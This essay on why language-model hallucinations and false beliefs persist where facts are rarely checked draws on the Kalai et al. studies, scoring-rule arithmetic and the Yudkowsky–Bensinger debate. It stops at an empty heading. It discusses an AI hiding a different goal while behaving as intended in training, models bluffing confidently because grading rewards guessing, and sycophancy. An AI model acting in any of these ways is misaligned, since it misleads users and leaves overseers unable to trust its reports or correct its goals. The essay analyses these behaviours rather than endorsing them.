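# Persistence of false beliefs where measurement is sparse

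## The claim that reality corrects false beliefs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text and generate text, mostly in answer to questions. Their answers are usually right on well-documented matters, but they are wrong much more often about obscure people, rare facts and thinly documented fields. They may give a date that is off by months, or cite a dissertation nobody wrote or a court case that never took place, and a wrong answer tends to sound as confident as a right one. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A well-known argument about advanced artificial intelligence holds that a capable learner ends up with an accurate picture of the world because its mistakes keep being penalised. If so, hallucinations about obscure matters are temporary. But the argument may hold only where mistakes are regularly penalised, in which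 case very capable systems could stay confidently wrong about whatever is seldom checked.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, year and university, and all the titles and years were wrong.

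Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Albert Einstein's birthday, though they did not ask DeepSeek-V3 for that date in the same trial. Other people's birthdays may appear only once in the training text, in an obituary for instance, or never.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it had no settled answer. It produced a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. A false belief, by contrast, is a wrong claim that a model asserts consistently, uses in its reasoning and defends when a user challenges it. The two kinds of mistake may have different causes and remedies.

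Not all models fail in this way, either. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as the answer for an unknown species. About a third of the answers still sorted a nonexistent microbe into a group, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. The link between error and rarity seems to extend beyond any single failure. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built around concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it.

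### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Before training, the weights are close to random, and so are the predictions.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. A training program runs through an enormous body of text, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The comparison yields a number called the loss. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

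loss = −log p(correct token)

Suppose the training text gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March. A model that gave "March" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 at that word, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. In a gradient update, the program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The change this makes to the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the token already had, so the correction is large when the model is badly wrong and shrinks as it gets the answer right. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and each time the update removes some of the remaining error.

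Almost everything a model learns about the world comes through this loop, which compares the model's predictions with text. The text is often a good record of the world, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that pretraining also takes in the errors, biases and outdated information in the text, and that it stops at a fixed cutoff date. Where a mistake is common in writing, predicting the mistake lowers the model's loss.

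A language model can produce false statements even if its training text contains none. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the best the model can do is give each day a probability of about 1/365, and further training on other people's birthdays won't improve on that. If it then writes out one of those dates, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in general, a model that fits the distribution of error-free training text well will still generate some errors. A program that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer be modelling language.

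Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers collect answers from the model, have graders score them, and update the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The graders may be other models, people who compare two replies, or programs that check answers against a key. This process also penalizes errors, provided the grader notices them. Human graders have their own weaknesses, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* attributes sycophancy, a tendency of models to agree with the user, to this stage.

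Grading also affects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Under the most common scheme, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a one in 365 chance of being right has an expected score of about 0.003, so abstaining is never the best policy, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine used binary grading with no credit for abstaining. Vempala (2025), a co-author of that work, argues in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of post-training destroys calibration, which is the agreement between the probability a model gives to claims and the share of them that are true.

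The remedy that both the paper and the talk propose is to charge for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues would state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, answering is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and nobody with a one in 365 chance should offer a date. So the penalty for a confident error is partly a matter of how people choose to keep score.

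### The argument from Yudkowsky and Bensinger

The best-known statement of the claim that reality corrects false beliefs is part of an argument that artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, would be lethal to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 43 reasons to expect this in *AGI ruin* (2022). In items 21 and 22, he tries to explain why an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour would.

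In item 21, Yudkowsky says that some questions have something like a single answer, or a narrow set of answers, such as what the environment is really like and how to find out about it. Training pushes a learner towards those answers because, in his words, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A defective way of forming beliefs, which he calls a broken belief-updater, also produces bad predictions. These raise the loss, and a gradient update repairs the defect in a way that fits easily with everything else the system predicts.

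Yudkowsky adds in item 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. Humans walked on the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for spaceflight, and he explains this by arguing that a compact set of thinking methods works across any environment with enough structure. A few items later, he gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a system has trained on many sums and learned the common core of arithmetic, and someone then tries to make it hold, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may survive on problems like those in training, but Yudkowsky expects it to fail on new problems far from them, because everything else in the system conflicts with it.

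Soares, who also writes from MIRI's side of the debate, describes accurate thinking as an "attractor well" because many different training situations teach the same lessons about it, and a learner that starts to learn them tends to keep going. People likewise corrected their past errors in arithmetic once they had worked out arithmetic properly.

Rob Bensinger, another MIRI writer, made the argument more concretely in the comments below Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett had argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was good enough at telling valuable outcomes from bad ones that MIRI should consider alignment easier than it once had. Bensinger replied that a system acquires knowledge and preferences in different ways. Deep understanding of psychology, astrophysics, biochemistry or economics requires good reasoning, and a defect that spoils learning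 in one of these domains will probably cause large defects in the others, so it has many chances to show up. Bensinger also said that to get an accurate model of the world economy into an AI, one would give it sound habits of inference, some basic knowledge and the ability to seek out new information, and let it work out the complicated part, rather than give it a long list of facts to repeat.

Neither writer sets the argument out in steps, but as a case for accurate beliefs it needs four:

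1. A false belief leads to false predictions.
2. The world, or a record of it, tests those predictions.
3. A failed test changes the belief.
4. Learners that go through this correction converge on the truth.

How well premise 1 holds depends on how many other predictions rely on the belief. A learner that thought copper was an insulator would make wrong predictions about wiring, motors and lightning rods. The conductivity of copper is therefore a connected belief, meaning that getting it wrong would make other, well-tested predictions fail. A learner with the wrong date for Kalai's birthday would get very little else wrong. Believing that 222 + 222 = 555 would also make other well-tested predictions fail, which is why that example makes the argument look so strong.

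Premise 3 describes pretraining well, since a gradient update follows every failed prediction more or less automatically, but it describes a released model badly. According to *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a review of the debate around Soares's argument, a person who sees that an idea makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes it from the next generation of textbooks. The review finds nothing analogous in the foundation models available when it appeared, which accumulated new knowledge either in training or within a single context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. On that account, a user who corrects a chatbot about the date changes the conversation but not the model's weights.

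Item 20 of Yudkowsky's own list gives a reason to be cautious about premise 4. Yudkowsky writes there that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so the best predictive model of their answers will include those errors. He raises this as a difficulty for teaching values, but it applies equally to facts whenever the correction comes from a mistaken rater or text. Learners given the same faulty corrections could agree closely and all be wrong, so convergence between models does not by itself establish that they are right.

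### Beliefs and the machinery that forms them

Yudkowsky's two sentences about reality hitting back, one on wrong beliefs and one on broken belief-updaters, make claims of different strength. If training corrects particular beliefs, then a learner's mistake about a particular river or chemist will sooner or later run into contrary evidence. The claim that training corrects the machinery, so that bad methods of inference will not last, is much easier to defend. A learner tests its method of inference every time it uses it, on any subject, so even a learner that never meets a question about some remote field will have tried out its reasoning on thousands of other questions.

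Kalai and colleagues give an example of the difference. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. The model probably failed because it receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. A model with that method can also count letters in words that nobody has tested it on, so one improvement can correct many answers, most of them never tested individually.

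No comparable improvement would let a model work out Kalai's birthday. The number of Ds in a word is a systematic fact, which follows from a rule, while a birthday is an arbitrary fact, which a learner can know only by encountering it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) bases its mathematics on this distinction. In its model of arbitrary facts, the training data give no clue to which of the unseen candidates are true, however clever the learner. For systematic facts, according to the paper, there is no statistical reason why a language model must hallucinate. As far as it goes, that result fits Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's argument quite well, since the correction they describe should extend to whatever good reasoning can work out.

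Good reasoning should help with birthdays too, because a model that cannot work out a date can still judge that it does not know it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes accuracy, which will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, from hallucinations, which are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3's three dates therefore reflect a fault in its reasoning as well as gaps in its knowledge, since the prompt invited it not to answer and it still gave a date each time. A fault of that kind should have shown up in many domains and been corrected many times.

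Whether training corrects it seems to vary from model to model. In the experiment with invented microbes, gpt-5-nano recognised fake names most reliably, at 99.5%, slightly ahead of the larger gpt-5 at 97.5%. The worst model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, recognised 8%. The high scores support the claim about machinery, since none of the 200 species existed and no model could have learned about them. But the smaller OpenAI model's higher score suggests that abstaining does not simply increase with general ability, and binary grading is a plausible reason. A model gains by guessing when it is post-trained under such a grader, so the feedback that is supposed to repair the machinery makes part of it worse.

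Yudkowsky's list is about whether an AI will be capable enough to be dangerous, so one wrong birthday is not a fair objection to it. A system can design excellent machines while being mistaken about many private facts. The birthday does count against the broader reading that people often give the argument, that capable systems end up with true beliefs about everything. Bensinger's version accommodates such errors more easily than Yudkowsky's because it has the system look for information, and none of the three chatbots that invented Kalai's dissertation had searched the web.

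### Whether a loss can correct values as well

Item 21 contrasts beliefs with values: many sets of goals are internally consistent, and reality does not correct a system whose goals match its training on the cases tested and diverge elsewhere. Below Barnett's post, a commenter called 1a3orn disputed this, arguing that a model is penalised by its loss function, which developers choose. If half of the training examples, and half of the examples in every later test, reward the model for doing what its makers want, then it will be penalised as much for wrong preferences as for wrong facts. Bensinger answered with an AI that its makers want to care about diamonds. If it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do so, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want, it will behave as they hoped, and no penalty will distinguish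 it from an AI with the intended goal. Bensinger added that skills tend to develop together, so that getting better at one Atari game helps with others, but no skill brings a love of diamonds with it, and having half of the right goal creates no pressure towards the other half. 1a3orn was unconvinced by the last point, replying that a model that has learned never to lie, but has missed the exceptions people make, can be penalised for that too, and that feedback usually becomes more detailed as learning goes on. 1a3orn seems to be right about the mechanics, since a gradient update works the same way whatever the loss rewards. Bensinger's diamond case still holds, though, because none of the training examples reveals the difference between the two goals.

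The same reasoning applies to factual beliefs as well as goals. Take two models that are alike except that one has the right date for Kalai's birthday and the other a wrong one. They incur the same loss on text that never mentions the date and get the same marks on an exam that never tests it, so the wrong date is as safe from correction as the secret interest in pi. Correcting it would take a measurement, meaning any event in training or use in which the world, or a record of it, can count against what a model predicts or asserts. Measurement density is how often, and by how many independent routes, a belief is exposed to such events. It is very high for Einstein's birthday and close to zero for the birthdays of most people who have ever lived. It may be similarly low for the details of small scientific fields or the contents of a rarely cited paper. Yudkowsky and Bensinger more or less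 assume that a wrong prediction will be tested. That assumption, premise 2, is doubtful where measurement is sparse.

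## What counts as a measurement of a belief

When a model predicts a biography in pretraining, the text measures the model's belief about Kalai's birthday once if it gives the date, and not at all if it doesn't. Measurements can also come from a grader's judgement in post-training and from what happens when someone relies on an answer.

### Three channels

Pretraining supplies by far the most measurements, because every token of the training text tests a prediction. Nobody has to choose which facts to test. The text covers each topic roughly in proportion to how much people have written about it.

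Post-training covers much less, since someone has to choose each question and something has to grade each answer. SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual knowledge, has 4,326 questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such a test can count against a model even without a gradient update, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly based on test scores. But the scoring rule determines what the test measures. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than its GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes far fewer errors.

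Once people use a model, events can test its claims more directly. A program crashes, a traveller finds the museum closed, or a judge cannot find the case. These events are the closest to what Yudkowsky means by reality hitting back. Kalai and colleagues compare models with students, who also bluff in exams but learn outside school that inventing birthdays is embarrassing. When a chatbot invents a fact, the user is usually the one embarrassed. The event still counts as a measurement, but it affects the model's weights only if somebody records it and a developer trains the model on the record.

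### What people wrote and what is true

Most measurements of language models therefore compare them with text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why this differs from comparing them with the world, using the example of a coin that lands heads more than half the time. A model that continues text should write "heads" as often as people do in similar passages. If a user wants the best guess about the next toss, the model should always answer "heads", because that maximises accuracy. If the user wants to know the coin's bias, the model should state the probability of heads. Pretraining only trains a model to match how often people write "heads", which may differ from how often the coin lands heads.

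The mismatch can arise even when every statement in the training text is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. The likely cause is reporting bias, the habit of mentioning what is unusual and leaving out what everyone knows. The people who wrote about green bananas described them correctly, but a model that fits their sentences well gets the usual colour of bananas wrong.

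*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark designed to provoke errors that models copy from mistaken writers. It calls these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are probable given the training text. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) gives as an example the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 70% of the passages on some question repeat a myth and 30% give the truth, with nothing in the context to tell them apart. The lowest loss then goes to a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the truth 0.9 and the myth 0.1 would pay an extra

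0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03

each time the question came up. This belief is measured densely, and every round of training pushes it further from the truth. *TruthfulQA* accordingly predicts that larger models, which fit their training text more closely, should produce more imitative falsehoods if developers change nothing else. Developers have changed other things since, and Kalai and colleagues count common misconceptions among the errors that post-training reduces.

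Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Are language models rational?* and doubt that a model with only pretraining has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the text harder to predict. Even a world model, the internal structure that produces a learner's predictions about many questions, could be inaccurate without being defective if a simpler picture of the world fitted the text better. They think post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard. By that argument, the same wrong date could be a harmless by-product after pretraining and a false belief after post-training, even if the weights that produce it had hardly changed.

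There is still a strong case that predicting text tests a model's understanding of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview, quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case with an imagined transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the answer, a model has to work out what the professor knows and how the professor would apply it, which takes about as much knowledge of physics as the professor has.

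*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) draws a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesises that a model learns to recognise clusters of authors who tend to be truthful, and so can separate truth from falsehood without anyone labelling statements as true. If that is right, a model trained on the 70% myth may still represent the truth and state it when the context suggests a careful writer.

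These arguments are persuasive about physics, where one principle helps predict many sentences by many authors, but much less persuasive about arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

### Frequency, independence and connections

How densely a belief is measured depends partly on how often its subject comes up, which researchers can estimate from text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) searches English Wikipedia for single sentences that probably express a given fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often the names of 215 countries and territories occur in the pretraining text of OLMo-2-13B, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this kind of distribution, in which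 a few items take most of the mentions, as typical of the web text that models learn from.

How often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether the tests of it are independent. If a thousand websites copy a wrong date from one encyclopedia entry, the training program makes a thousand comparisons that all trace back to one record, and each counts in full toward the loss. A birth certificate and a school register that agree are better evidence than the thousand websites, though they contribute almost nothing to the loss.

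A belief that is rarely tested directly can still be tested through its connections to other subjects. For example, texts about wiring and motors help to test beliefs about the conductivity of copper. The four examples below differ in all these respects.

| Belief | How often something tests it | How independent the tests are | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthday | Constantly in text, often in quizzes | Many texts, most of them copying a few records | His age at various events |
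| A private person's birthday | Once, perhaps in an obituary, or never | One record at most | Almost nothing |
| 222 + 222 = 444 | Rarely this sum, constantly addition | Textbooks, calculators, working programs | Much of arithmetic |
| A court citation | Often for landmark cases, rarely for most | Court records, plus briefs that copy each other | The argument that relies on the case |

A model can get Einstein's birthday right through repetition alone. It can get a sum right without repetition if it has learned addition, but in practice learning a rule doesn't fully make up for a lack of repetition. *Embers of autoregression* predicts that the frequency of words in internet text will affect language models even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list, and presents extensive evidence that it does. So a model can apply even a well-tested rule less reliably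 to unusual material.

A paper's title usually appears on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues observe that few references should therefore be singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can therefore get an arbitrary fact wrong even when that fact appears repeatedly in its training data.

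### The pressure on a rare fact

A wrong date for Kalai's birthday costs a model nothing on text that never mentions the date. On tokens that a belief does affect, a model with the false belief has a higher loss than an otherwise identical model with the true one, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to the correct token. The false belief therefore raises the average loss by

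Δ*L* = *f* · ln(*p*<sub>true</sub> / *p*<sub>false</sub>),

where *f* is the share of all tokens that the belief affects, and *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub> are the probabilities from the model with the true belief and the model with the false one. If the ratio varies from token to token, its average logarithm goes in its place.

Suppose a model with the true belief gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and one with the false belief gives it 0.01. The false belief then adds ln 90, or about 4.5 nats, to the loss on that token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the fact matters at one token in 10<sup>10</sup>, the false belief raises the average loss by 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> nats per token. At one token in 10<sup>6</sup>, the increase is ten thousand times larger, although the model is just as wrong each time. In a training text of ten trillion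 tokens, the rarer fact would still come up about a thousand times. A fact that came up only once would put a thousandth as much pressure on the model to correct its belief.

The formula includes connections through *f*, since every token that the belief helps to predict counts towards *f*, but it does not include independence. If the text contains the falsehood rather than the truth, the model with the false belief gives the higher probability to the token that appears, so the logarithm is negative and the false belief lowers the loss.

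With unlimited capacity and training time, a model would eventually correct even a false belief that added very little to its loss. Real models have limited amounts of both. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, and that it learns the most frequently needed pieces first. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), if the *k*-th piece matters on a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of tokens, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from *b* to *a*, then it lowers the average loss by *p<sub>k</sub>*(*b* − *a*). This has the same form as the loss added by a false belief. The paper assumes that *p<sub>k</sub>* falls off as a power of *k*, and that each piece takes up a fixed number of parameters, so a network of a given size learns the most useful pieces until it runs out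 of room. The paper also assumes that a network can learn a piece only if it occurs some minimum number of times in the distinct training text. Adding parameters therefore does not help with pieces that are too rare, and rereading the same text adds no new rare facts.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ordering on artificial data about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. The researchers divided the facts into four groups by frequency and trained models of increasing size. Small models learned only the most frequent group, and larger ones gradually added the rarer facts. At each size, the model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency and hallucinated, even though those facts might have appeared many times in its training data. The data were synthetic, but they let the researchers control frequency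 exactly, and the results fit the formula well.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider an idealised model that has limited memory and judges whether statements are true, where the true ones are a tiny, patternless fraction of all plausible statements. They prove that, under the logarithmic loss, the best use of the memory is to give every true statement high confidence, rather than to be unsure about facts the model lacks room for. Each false statement gets either zero confidence or the same high confidence as the true ones.

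The reason is that excluding falsehoods takes memory. In the simplest case, where a model accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the falsehoods, Guo and Li's theorem puts the memory required at log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per fact. An error rate of 1% requires about 6.6 bits per fact, and each further halving requires one more. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones that they fine-tuned on book numbers. They also argue that a real model's memory goes first to grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge, because these reduce the loss more. That would leave relatively little memory for birthdays, however many parameters the model has.

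### Invented court cases

Chatbots sometimes cite precedents that do not exist when lawyers use them to draft briefs. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), another page on their book's website. In real briefs, lawyers cite real cases and never write that they don't know the case law. When a model trained on such briefs lacks a precedent, a plausible fake is closer to what a lawyer would have written than "I don't know" is, and training on text prediction reinforces the closer match.

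Pretraining scores the probability that a model assigned to each token of a real brief, rather than comparing real paragraphs with invented ones. In *Jones v. Parmley*, one of the genuine cases on the page, a model that predicts a citation after "Jones" might give "v." a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. A model that predicts an apology might give it 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. At the second name, a model that has not learned the case can only spread its probability over thousands of surnames, so its loss will be high, though still lower than that of a model that predicts no name there. Training on many briefs therefore teaches the form of a citation thoroughly but very little about the content of any particular one. If the model then generates text from those probabilities, it produces a well-formed citation with the wrong names and numbers.

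Yudkowsky and Soares add that a request to say "I don't know" may not help. The model may follow the instruction by writing as a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the precedent, and so has no ignorance to admit. Training strengthened whatever machinery produces the citations, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether that machinery amounts to a wish to imitate lawyers.

Training text contains many admissions of ignorance. In discussing OpenAI's GPT-3, *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that these come from people who know different things from the model. A lawyer's "I don't know" shows where the lawyer's knowledge ends, which is of little use to a model that was trained on far more cases and reproduces them less exactly. Kalai and colleagues show that adding abstentions to an error-free training text would not remove most hallucinations.

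When a model invents a precedent, training has corrected the form of the citation, but to match the text of legal briefs, which almost always have a citation at that point. The problem with the content is closer to sparse measurement. A brief that cites *Jones v. Parmley* is evidence against a model's prediction of another name, but most cases come up too rarely for the model to learn much this way. Fake cases are even less likely to be corrected. The page's made-up example, *Carson v. Haddonfield*, supposedly appeared in volume 115 of a series of court reports in 2005, and the training text is unlikely to include a statement that this case doesn't exist.

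The citation does conflict with other facts, though. The volumes in the series appear in order, and volume 165 contains a real case from 1999, so volume 115 cannot date from 2005. A model that had learned the numbering could have detected the error even if the case was absent from its training data. Training on text prediction encourages learning the numbering to some extent, because it helps predict the years in real citations, but it never requires the model to check its own citations.

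Post-training could require that. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might cure hallucinations in theory, but say that in practice training for user satisfaction has produced flattery while the hallucinations continued. Their verdict is too sweeping, since Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but it is fair to the extent that user satisfaction is a poor test of whether a cited case exists. A much better test would be a program that looked up every citation during training and lowered the score for those it could not find. But it would not help correct the knuckle-cracking myth if it checked the claim against the texts that had spread it.

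## Confident errors, guesses and gaps in knowledge

A program that looked up every citation would penalise an invented case regardless of why the model produced it. The usefulness of other remedies depends on the cause, since the model may have a false belief or may have picked the citation more or less at random.

A model that gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, as DeepSeek-V3 once did, may be wrong for one of several reasons. It may have a stable false belief, perhaps because it confused Kalai with someone else in training, and now connect him with 3 July as firmly as it connects Einstein with 14 March. It may be guessing from a weak association with summer in its weights, and give a specific day without expressing doubt. It may have stored the right date, which is in autumn, but fail to recall it when the question is worded this way. Or it may have no information about the date, and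 enough evidence of that gap to say so, but give a date anyway.

Four simple tests help to tell these states apart. These are the results one would expect for the 3 July answer:

| State | Ask ten times | Ask how sure it is | Reword the question | Say the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable false belief | 3 July nearly every time | Very sure | 3 July again, and a star sign and age that fit it | It defends 3 July |
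| Guess stated as fact | Mostly summer dates | Unsure, but better than 1 in 365 | Other summer dates | It offers another summer date |
| Knowledge stored but not recalled | Wrong dates, sometimes the right one | Varies | The right date for some wordings | It often finds the right date |
| Gap it could have admitted | Dates from all over the year | About 1 in 365, or "I don't know" | Unrelated dates | It withdraws the answer |

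Asking the same question repeatedly is the quickest way to expose a guess, but it can mislead. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will give the same date ten times even when other dates are almost as likely. A model may also give a default date for anyone whose birthday it hasn't learned. Asking for the birthdays of other obscure people would reveal such a default.

A model's stated confidence is most useful for finding gaps in its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity and its answers about how certain it is both help predict whether it is right. But a stated confidence number is itself generated text, so a tester has to compare it with how often the model is right when it gives that number.

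Rewording the question is the best test for stored knowledge, because a model may be able to retrieve a fact from one direction only. One known cause of hallucination that Kalai and colleagues list is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". A model that cannot give Kalai's birthday might therefore name Kalai when asked which computer scientist was born on that day.

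Challenging a model's answer tests whether it will defend a belief. But models tend to agree with users, so a withdrawn answer means little unless the same model stands by correct answers under the same pressure. The model's next answer can be more informative. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader reported that a model often gives the right information when asked again, and concluded that it had known the answer all along. Another replied that once a user has called an answer wrong, a different answer is the likely continuation. How much a corrected answer proves depends on the question. On a yes-or-no question, switching always turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model that picks at random among the 364 remaining dates will find Kalai's birthday about 0.3% of the time, so a correct second answer would be good evidence that the model had stored the date.

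### The case for calling them guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that language models say false things because they are guessing, as students do in exams. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", which Alexander reckons is right for about a tenth of such questions in American history. If the question is who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, "John Smith" has perhaps one chance in 10,000 of being right. Hardly any students write that, and even fewer invent an essay with a made-up historian, because they would be embarrassed. Embarrassment doesn't stop a language model, which was trained by guessing the next word. Alexander concludes that we should instead explain why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and he attributes this to companies reducing the habit in post-training.

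This view fits well with the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave, none of which was in the right season. It is also a reply to people who take hallucinations as proof that a model doesn't understand what is going on, since a student who bluffs may still understand the exam well.

Alexander's argument is less convincing about pretraining. He says that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones, but several of his readers objected. During pretraining the model spreads probability over all the dates, so any probability it gives to a wrong date is taken from the right one. Suppose it has no information about a birthday but gives 3 July a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other 364 days. If the text then gives one of those other days, the loss is ln 728, or about 6.6. A model that gave every day the same probability would have a loss of ln 365, or about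 5.9. Pretraining therefore does punish unfounded confidence, and the guess appears only later, when the software draws one date from the distribution. In line with this, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

Alexander also thinks that the model knows what it is doing. As evidence, he says that features related to deception are active in a model while it hallucinates, though he doesn't name a study. A reader pointed out that brain scans can distinguish true from false memories even when the person is equally convinced of both. An internal difference between true and false answers therefore doesn't show that the model is aware of bluffing. The same reader preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use for patients who tell false stories without meaning to deceive and sometimes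 hold on to them when confronted with the truth. Confabulation is much closer to a stable false belief than to a guess, and Alexander's account barely covers such beliefs. For example, a model that repeats the knuckle-cracking myth because it learned it from its training text is not bluffing.

Some errors occur because a model cannot use information in its prompt, rather than because it has a false belief or lacks information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an early kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model assigns the same probabilities to both sentences and will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it is trained on.

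"Shameless guess" describes many hallucinations well, particularly wrong birthdays and invented references, but it covers only two of the four states, the guess and the unadmitted gap.

### When guessing pays

Grading offers a simple explanation for those two states. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues' argument for this doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web. Such a model still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

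Kalai and colleagues compare a model that always indicates when it is uncertain with an otherwise similar one that always guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that each model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first model abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets four of them right by luck, so it scores 64 and ranks higher, even though it also gives users 36 false answers.

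With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the bluffing model's score drops to 28 while the honest one's stays at 60. The two tie when the penalty is a ninth of a point, because 36 errors then cancel the four lucky guesses. If the penalty is *k* points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. One of Alexander's readers, who sets zoology exams, deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 23%. A student who picks at random from five options then loses slightly on average, but one who picks from four still gains a little. According to Kalai and colleagues, several large exams penalise errors or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

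The penalty ought to reflect the harm an error does, and a wrong answer in a pub quiz does less harm than a wrong prescription. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include its threshold. Without one, only a model that is always right could be best for everyone, because the higher the penalty, the less a model should guess. They also want the penalties in the mainstream tests, arguing that a separate hallucination test would do little if a model that did well on it scored worse on all the others.

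Another of Alexander's readers doubted that more abstention would be an improvement, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would be the most reliable one but not worth running. A test of abstention therefore has to give credit for knowledge as well.

### AA-Omniscience

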